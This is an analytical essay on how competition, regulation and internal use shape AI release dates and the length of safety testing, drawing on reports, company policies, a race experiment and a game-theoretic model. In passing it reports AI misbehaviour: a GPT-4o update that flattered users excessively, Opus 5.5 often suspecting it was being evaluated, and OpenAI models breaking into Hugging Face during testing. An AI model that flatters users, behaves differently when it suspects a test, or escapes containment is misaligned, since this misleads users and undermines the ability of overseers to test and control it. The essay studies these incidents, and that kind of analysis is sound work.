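Internal use of a new model can also delay its release, because the machines that run it for the company's researchers could otherwise serve customers. If the researchers' use is worth more to the company than what customers would pay, the company has reason to postpone the release even when the model is finished and no rival launch is expected. Outsiders can't measure how often this happens, because companies don't publish how they divide computing capacity between internal use and customers.

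Regulation's effect on release timing is easier to study, because companies launch the same model in places with different rules. GovAI examined 68 cases in which a company had delayed or withheld a model in the EU or the UK after releasing it in the United States. American customers were already using these models, so something other than the research must have caused the delays. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product.

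Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its rules on training with personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

These findings show that law can determine when a model is released, though most releases reached Europe without a delay. GovAI would record no delay if a company postponed its American launch so that it could release a model everywhere at once. The researchers also had to infer companies' reasons from public sources, and a company that lacks computing capacity may prefer to blame EU rules for a delay.

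Under the EU's code of practice, outside evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests, which could affect launches everywhere. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may delay releases. Companies that followed the rule would need at least four weeks between a nearly final model and its launch. Among the outside tests from 2025 and 2026 in the table above, only METR's work on GPT-5 began that early. The rule may lengthen future intervals, but it doesn't seem to have determined many launch dates so far.

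In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls that made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for almost three weeks, although both models were finished, on sale and facing strong competition. An order like this can keep a model off the market even when it is ready and its developer is under pressure from rivals. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than Europe's own rules.

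### What release dates say about research

A release date is evidence that a company had reached a certain level of ability by that day, but weak evidence of when it reached that level or how far it had advanced since. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release because companies use their most capable systems to speed up research, and those choices help determine which products appear later and when. Anthropic's staff had already worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company offered it to partners.

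Changes in the wait between finishing a model and releasing it make it harder to measure a company's speed from its release dates. A constant wait would hardly matter, because the public would see the same progress a little late. But suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and releases each one 60 days later, so its releases are 90 days apart. If it cuts the wait to 30 days, the next release comes only 60 days after the previous one. The company appears to be working 50% faster, although its researchers' pace hasn't changed. Similarly, a company that lengthened its waits could appear to slow down even if its research was speeding up.

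Some important models may never be released. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for themselves, and a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper ones that had learned from it. The release date of a cheaper model would then be very weak evidence of when the large one was finished. These are predictions from a small group, but Anthropic has disclosed a similar case, in which unreleased models produced training data for Opus 5.

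Outsiders also know less about models they can't use. Companies normally publish test results when they release a system, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether they assess internal systems the same way. Mythos Preview was an exception because Anthropic published the model's test results without putting it on sale.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which hidden progress could make companies race harder. Two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to a maximum speed of one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below that maximum. If either company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can agree to keep pace with safety research, on the understanding that if one races ahead, the other will race too.

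The agreement is harder to keep if each company sees its rival's progress only after a lag, L, between development and release. A company that breaks the agreement can develop at full speed for the whole lag before the other finds out. This gives it a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the maximum development speed. If the lag is five months and g is 0.6, the lead is 5 × 0.4 = 2 months of development at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, no agreement holds, however short the lag, and when it is very high, one can hold however long the lag. In between, an agreement can hold only if the lag is short enough.

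Fudenberg and Koh cite a METR assessment of AI agents inside companies, published in May 2026, as evidence of a gap between internal and public abilities. Their model assumes a fixed lag and exactly two companies, so its numbers are only illustrative. But it shows why a company may not be reassured when its rival launches nothing for three months, since it can't tell whether the rival has slowed down or is using something better in private. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies to report on models before release, which would let each company respond to its rival's research without waiting for a launch.

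## Do rivals' launches shorten safety testing?

A rival's launch can shorten safety testing if it makes a company commit to a release date before the model is finished. OpenAI's single week of testing for GPT-4o seems to be the only case where insiders have linked shortened testing to a specific rival's event. The evidence is stronger that OpenAI's testing overall had become much shorter by early 2025. Competition probably contributed, but so did automation.

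### Why testing absorbs the delays

Testing comes near the end of development, so when the launch date is fixed, any earlier delay leaves less time for it. Suppose Alder has promised to launch on Tuesday 10 March and expects the final model on 17 February, which leaves 15 working days for tests. If training overruns by a week, which is a small delay in a project that may have taken six months, Alder loses a third of its testing time and has ten days left.

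If Alder won't postpone the launch, it can save time in three ways. It can give its testers ten days. It can start testing an unfinished version on 17 February and assume the results also hold for the final one. Or it can launch on time and publish its safety documents later. AI companies did all three in 2025. A rival's launch is only one possible reason for the fixed date. A conference or quarterly results would leave just as little time for testing.

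### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. According to the Investing.com summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their assessments and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" in its headline comes from a current tester. Because it draws on eight sources, the report is strong grade C evidence that testing had become shorter.

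The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change, because OpenAI was still improving that model during the six months and developing many of its tests for the first time. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time it needed for testing. Four days later, OpenAI argued in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its automated tests "can keep up with this faster cadence".

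OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests for every model it covers, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous ability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies and takes much longer.

This argument applies well to automated tests, because a model can answer thousands of questions about growing viruses in a few hours, however long the company has set aside for testing. It applies less well to tests in which people have to learn how to get the most out of a model. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of measurement as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.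 Users keep finding new techniques after a launch, and a shorter test leaves more techniques for users to find before testers do.

A company can also save time by testing for fewer risks. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A safety researcher had earlier questioned GPT-4o's rating in that category. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and that it would address persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

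Both summaries of the Financial Times article link the shorter tests to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of its competitors, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. Neither summary mentions a specific launch that OpenAI was trying to beat. Constant competitive pressure would shorten testing even when no rival was about to release anything. The evidence therefore suggests a sustained race more than a response to individual launches.

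### Testing one version and releasing another

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on checkpoints, copies of a model saved before training ends, instead of on the version it released. A former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

That may be true of many models, but a small change late in training can matter. Later that April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company said its tests had looked good but had not specifically measured flattery, and that some staff who tried the update had thought its behaviour felt slightly off. More time would not have made up for the missing test, but the episode shows that results from one version can be a poor guide to the next, even when the two have nearly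 the same abilities.

A company that has to start testing early could repeat its automated tests on the final version and publish both sets of results. This would add little delay if the tests are as fast as OpenAI suggests.

### Documents that arrive after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, but published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

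A preview does differ from general availability, but that was a weak defence here because Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users of its free app within days, well before it published how it had tested the model. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Google may have finished every planned test before 25 March and taken longer to write up the results, so the late document isn't evidence that testing was short. The delay mainly affects outsiders, who can't point out a missing test until the public is already using the model. It also makes it harder for competitors to find out how careful a company has been, and some of their own safety rules depend on that.

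### Has testing grown longer since?

There is little sign that rivals' launches have shortened safety testing. In late 2025 and early 2026, most outside testers whose access dates are known got a model only one or two weeks before its release. Those dates don't show how much testing the companies did themselves, and nobody publishes comparable dates for internal testing.

The best evidence of more thorough testing in 2026 is Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. According to Nolan, Anthropic said that the model had undergone its most rigorous alignment testing to date (tests of whether it behaves as its designers intend) and that outside groups had also evaluated it. This is the company's own claim, and it does not show that testing took longer, because better automated tests could have made the work both more thorough and shorter.

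Test results delayed some releases in 2026. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. A two-week test that can stop a launch offers more protection than a two-month test that managers will ignore, so evidence that managers act on bad results is at least as useful as evidence of how long testing lasted.

More time also can't solve every problem with testing. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, Opus 5.5 showed signs of often suspecting that it was being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a longer test may be no harder for it to pass.

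### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety rules that mention competitors. Those rules cover what the company does after testing finds a dangerous ability, not how many days testing should last.

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", with evidence to support that claim. The framework says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

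Suppose Alder and Birch both follow this rule and have equally strong safeguards. Neither can use the other as a reason to weaken them, because each has to stay above the other's level. The danger is a third company with weak safeguards and no such rule, because Alder and Birch could then both weaken their safeguards to just above that company's level. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards is the one that judges whether that condition is met.

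A less noticeable provision also concerns competitors. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is part of the ordinary review, and the three conditions don't apply to it. OpenAI could therefore approve a model partly because similar ones were already available, without announcing any adjustment.

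These rules date from April 2025. In a later document about its legal obligations, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the competitor clause.

Anthropic made a larger change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outrun its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which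 Anthropic kept in version 3.4, effective in July.

According to Semafor, Anthropic's condition is easier to meet than OpenAI's. OpenAI's requires that a rival has released a dangerous system with poor safeguards, while Anthropic's requires only that a rival is close behind, which has been true for most of 2026.

### The case for and against

The argument for OpenAI's clause is that safeguards have drawbacks, such as blocking legitimate requests from biologists or security researchers. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's unprotected model, OpenAI's restrictions mostly inconvenience honest users. The argument is strongest when the two models have very similar abilities. It also depends on assessing the combined risk from all companies, because ten companies could each add slightly to the danger and each conclude that its own share made no meaningful difference.

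GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. First, if Anthropic slowed down to add protections while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Second, the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

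The second reason is stronger because the fault it describes would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. A company that must stop work when a test gives a bad result has good reason to design a test that gives a better one. This supports changing what happens when a model reaches the threshold, but it doesn't support making that depend on a competitor's position.

The first reason holds only if Anthropic is more responsible than whichever company would overtake it. That may be true, but every developer can believe it about itself. If they all refuse to pause until they have a comfortable lead, none will pause in a close race, even those that would prefer everyone to stop.

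Holden Karnofsky led the development of the new policy, according to GovAI. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had never bound itself as tightly as people thought, because it warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if it had meant one, and called the change from an unconditional policy "massive".

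The commenter is right about the effect on outsiders. An unconditional promise to pause would have let a competitor or a regulator predict what Anthropic would do after a bad test result. Under the new policy, they also have to know how Anthropic rates its lead. Karnofsky's point still matters, though. The promise was always partly conditional, because Anthropic could revise it whenever its rivals refused to make the same one.

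### Calls to slow the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman supported him on X. Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

These calls fit Anthropic's revised policy, since a company that thinks stopping alone would only help its rivals should want everyone to slow down together. They also suit the companies already ahead, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect those companies' profits.

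Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models ten days after Amodei's post. Nolan points out that these were not frontier models, because they weren't a major step up in ability. Amodei and Altman had asked for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier, so the launches didn't break any promise. Besides making claims about its testing, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the safeguards it had previously kept for its more advanced Fable 5.1. According to AFP, OpenAI's main claim about its two models was that they handled tasks substantially better than Anthropic's best.

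A slowdown limited to frontier models would leave much of the pressure on testing. A company that releases a cheaper model every few weeks still has to test each one, and the price war gives it a reason to hurry. Cheaper models also reach more people. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month, said that neither company was acting responsibly.

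### A race played for two pounds

Experiments can test whether competition makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

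Unsafe also paid more in the round itself, as the table shows.

| Your choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

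Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent.

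The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the worry that one company's haste spreads to others, though the researchers caution that they can't treat the association as causal.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant by the usual standard in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimates point the other way for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Choosing Unsafe also puts players ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position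 from that of the player's habits.

The prize also makes Unsafe unusually attractive. If both players in the 90 per cent group choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and each earns 9 + 50 = 59 units. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player would face a 10 per cent risk of a setback but otherwise win outright, for an expected payoff of (8 + 2.4 + 100) × 0.9, or about 99 units. AI companies seldom face such an incentive, because a small lead on launch day doesn't win the whole market.

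There are other reasons not to apply the results directly to companies. The risk in the game fell only on the winner, whereas a poorly tested model can harm people outside the company. The players were anonymous, so they had no reputation to protect, and they faced no regulators or lawsuits. After every round, they also saw exactly what their opponents had chosen. A company usually can't see whether a rival has skipped a test, so imitation would depend on leaks, news reports and published safety documents.

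A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution. It ran the same race with seven language models as players, in games of up to five. Models that chose Unsafe equally often could respond quite differently to their opponents, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, and describing the same game differently could change the models' choices.

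### Secrecy and the temptation to break a slowdown

If OpenAI and Anthropic did agree to slow down, each would have to decide whether to keep its word while the other couldn't see what it was building. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company is more tempted to break such an agreement the longer its rival would take to find out and start racing too.

A worked example shows how much the delay matters. Take a company's profits to rise with its own ability and fall, half as strongly, with its rival's. Let safety research advance at half the maximum speed of development, and let disaster strike at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time whenever AI is ahead of safety. With a discount rate of 3, a company that keeps the agreement earns 1 / 2.5 = 0.40. One that breaks it and is never discovered earns 1 / 2.3, or about 0.43, while one discovered at once earns 1 / 2.8, or about 0.36. For a delay of L, the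 earnings lie between those two values:

earnings from breaking the agreement = 0.435 − 0.078 × e^(−2.3L)

| Delay before the rival finds out | Earnings from breaking the agreement | Earnings from keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
| 0.35 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

With these numbers, the agreement holds only if the delay is at most about 0.35. The units are arbitrary, so this can't be converted into months. Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies racing is also a stable outcome, whatever the delay, because neither gains by slowing down alone if it expects the other to race. Even a short delay therefore doesn't guarantee restraint.

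Safety testing is part of this delay. If Alder tests a finished model for two months instead of two weeks, Birch learns about the model roughly six weeks later. Longer testing could therefore make the companies more suspicious of each other and make an agreement to slow down harder to keep. The evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised could solve this problem by reporting on a model's abilities while the company is still testing it.

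In the model, an AI system creates no risk until its release, which leaves out the harm a system can do during long private testing. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. An extra month of testing can prevent harm after a launch, but only if the company can contain the system for that month.
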